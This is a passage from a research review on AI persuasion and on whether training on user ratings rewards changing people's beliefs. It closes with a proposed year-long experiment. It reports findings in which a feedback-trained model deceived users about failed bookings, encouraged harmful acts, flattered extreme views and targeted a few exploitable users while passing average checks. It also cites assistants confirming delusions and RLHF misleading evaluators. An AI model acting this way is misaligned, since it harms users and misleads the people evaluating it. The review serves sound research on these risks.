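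In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used AI to try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to what they had written, while the rest discussed an unrelated topic.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, politics and other basic details.

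*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular stance. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Effect | Last measurement |
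|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Stated attitude to social media | About 0.2 standard deviations towards the assistant's side | Soon after writing |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | About 20% lower | Two months later |
| Salvi and colleagues | Agreement with the opponent's side | 81% higher odds of greater agreement with GPT-4 given personal details than with a human given none | After the debate |
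| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a political statement | 9.4 points out of 100, on average | One month later, when 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained |

The conspiracy result has held up well. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Claude Sonnet 4, likewise found that the chatbot succeeded despite people knowing it was an AI. Deference to a machine therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

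The debate result is weaker than it first looked. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 for that comparison, so the experiment can't establish that the details helped. In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points. The human debaters were also a weak comparison, because in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue.

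In Britain, models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than only telling it to persuade, but it also made some models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to invent evidence, it became no more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

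People don't always notice the influence. Among participants whose assistant argued against their view of social media, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and more than half called them balanced and reasonable. These participants still wrote most of their sentences themselves.

These experiments measured beliefs and stated attitudes, and none measured a lasting change in what people want. Beliefs and attitudes are part of a person's cognitive state, but changing them may not change how the person would score an agent's actions. Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in wants, because they found changes in what people intended to do about conspiracies. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes political experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates more than video advertising usually does.

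The experiments also tested whether people moved towards a position that researchers had chosen. Tomašev and colleagues cite three of these experiments as evidence that assistants influence users, but their model requires assistants to pull users towards the users' own recorded values, which none of the experiments tested.

### Whether training rewards influence

Work on this question began with recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away the people whose clicks it predicts badly. If it drives people away, satisfaction among the remaining users could rise without anyone having changed their mind. Krueger et al. call an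 incentive to change the users hidden when a learning algorithm doesn't act on it, and they showed that changing the training procedure can make the algorithm act on it.

Their clearest test is a game that an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

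Cooperating lowers an agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always gives the higher immediate score, so an algorithm that optimizes only the present step should defect, and ordinary training did produce agents that defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has recently cooperated is receiving the benefit, so it tends to score well at selection. Cooperation often spread in large populations, even though each agent's own learning rule did not account for future rewards. Rotating agents between copies of the game largely prevented this, because one agent's cooperation then benefited another agent.

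In a simulated news recommender, the same selection method raised accuracy faster but also moved users' interests further, and rotation didn't help. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can accelerate drift but not how far real readers would move. As with YouTube's retrained predictions, giving the algorithm a short horizon may not be enough to prevent drift. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of a chatbot earns the best ratings is also running a selection process, which may favour versions that have already changed their users.

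Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, brought the question to chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated this cycle:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users rate its answers.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned the best ratings, and less likely to produce the kinds that earned the worst.

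They chose four situations in which bad conduct could earn good ratings:

| Situation | Why bad conduct paid | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence | The user welcomed encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking that fails | The user couldn't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user unsure whether to try something harmful | The user enjoyed it and rated later messages higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
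| A political question | The user welcomed agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model picked up these habits within a few cycles. When only 2% of the users seeking therapy would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave such encouragement only to them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, so an evaluator who checked the model's average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

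The remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model helped more in some situations. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about success but not from discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

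This is good evidence that ratings can train a model to exploit the people who give them, but weaker evidence that ratings train a model to change what people want. The user who wanted encouragement to take drugs wanted it before the conversation began. The unsure user is a better example of influence, because the model raised the chance that the user would do something harmful. But Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic. They designed the simulated users to reward bad conduct, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether slower influence would emerge.

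Real people have taken part in related tests. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Hackenburg and colleagues made belief change itself the goal. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The persuasiveness gain was about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

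So a system that selects replies for their effect on opinions does change opinions more, but this doesn't show whether selecting for ordinary approval has the same effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into, for example, confirming a dubious belief or making a moral decision for the user. They then generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers neither raised nor lowered by much how often the chosen answers did such things.

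### What happens in real conversations

For deployed assistants, the broadest evidence comes from the same study's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The screening kept nearly 90% of the relevant conversations, so the totals probably miss some cases.

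A severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds the researchers studied appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The falsehoods usually came from users rather than Claude. A user would voice a suspicion, such as that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would return with a more elaborate version. Direct signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%.

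These figures don't measure how much Claude changed anyone. The researchers saw single conversations, and they had no record of what people believed beforehand and no comparison group that hadn't used an assistant. Someone who already suspected a plot might have become just as convinced on an internet forum.

Users' ratings are more informative about incentives. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave above-average approval to risky conversations, including those in which they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average when they showed signs of having made choices against their values, probably because many had already expressed regret. Training on these ratings might therefore reward an AI system for harming users in ways they don't recognise, although it would discourage harm they notice.

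The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, since the rates also increased within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The timing overlaps with the release of new Claude models, but that doesn't show the models caused the rise.

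### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can accept all these results and still expect little lasting change. The co-writing effect was small, and researchers measured it soon after the task. More than half of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes had disappeared after a month. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot defending economists' consensus views changed fewer minds when people thought it was biased.

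Making models larger may not make them much more persuasive either. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that further increases in size added less and less persuasiveness, although the results might differ for longer conversations. This is only partly reassuring, because training seems to matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that they believe differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

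People also look for agreement. Many users in the Claude study asked for verdicts on their partners or confirmation of their theories, and an assistant that agrees with them hasn't necessarily changed their minds. In Bob's case, the assistant may be keeping him in θ_influenced rather than putting him there, which is still influence if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

The evidence on recommenders is mixed. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues, the designers decided how users would drift. The study of people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 election involved real users and found less polarisation among them. But it tested the whole platform, so it can't show that a ranking algorithm had learned to polarise people rather than passed on what their friends and politicians were posting.

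Small average effects don't rule out large effects on a few people. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be one point, which a persuasion experiment might report as negligible. The model that Williams and colleagues trained was selective in roughly this way. The experiments also tested only one or a few short conversations, while many people talk to an assistant every day. Nobody knows whether the effects add up over repeated conversations or fade between them.

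On current evidence, AI systems can shift people's beliefs and attitudes, and training on approval can teach a model to exploit people who reward bad conduct. It is still unknown whether deployed systems have learned to change people's lasting preferences because doing so improves their ratings.

### Consequences for the choice of standard

These findings weigh most against judging an agent by ratings given in the moment. A model can earn high ratings by hiding a failed booking or confirming a delusion. Collecting ratings later would correct the booking case, since the traveller eventually discovers that there is no ticket. It would also capture the regret of people who sent messages that Claude had drafted. It would help much less with people who adopted a false belief, most of whom showed no regret. An idealised judge could correct those cases, because the mistake is about facts, not what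 the person ultimately cares about.

The conspiracy experiments add to the case against the more cautious standards. Serving a believer's starting preferences could preserve a belief that a short conversation can weaken, and the constrained standard could forbid the conversation. Someone who values true beliefs will probably want an exception for good evidence. The British results show why that exception needs a check on accuracy, since a conversation that presents a lot of evidence can also contain many errors. The co-writing results suggest also checking whether people know that the system is taking a side.

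None of this helps much with the weighted sum of selves or the veto for every self. The researchers didn't ask people beforehand how they would judge the change, so we can't compare their earlier and later judgments.

### A year-long experiment

A direct test would vary how developers train an assistant, and then measure the people who use it:

1. Before the experiment, ask participants about their values, what they want from an assistant, and how they would and wouldn't like to change over the year. Have them rate a fixed set of answers that no later training will alter.
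2. Randomly give them one of three versions of the same assistant. Developers retrain one every few weeks on its users' immediate ratings, retrain another on ratings that users give a month later, and never train the last on user ratings. A further group receives no assistant.
3. After three, six and twelve months, repeat the questions and have everyone rate the fixed answers again.
4. Withdraw the assistants and repeat the measurements six months later.

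The most useful comparison is between people whose assistant learned from immediate ratings and people whose assistant learned from no ratings. Both groups use an assistant, so a difference between them would come from the training. If the immediate-ratings group came to rate the fixed answers more highly than the other group did, they would have become easier to please, since both groups would be rating the same answers.

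The groups would have to be large. Suppose training shifted people by 0.2 standard deviations, as the co-writing assistant did, and 40% of that shift lasted. Researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group at the end of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining shift of 0.08 standard deviations. If 2% of people were susceptible, each group would include only 49 of them, so the researchers would have to recruit more people who seemed likely to be susceptible. They would also have to monitor those people closely and stop the trial for anyone who was being harmed.

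If the two groups still looked alike after a year, even among their most susceptible members, the incentive to change people would be less of a practical concern for assistants of that kind. If people in the immediate-ratings group had changed and approved of the change, researchers could compare their approval with what they had said at the start about how they wanted to change.
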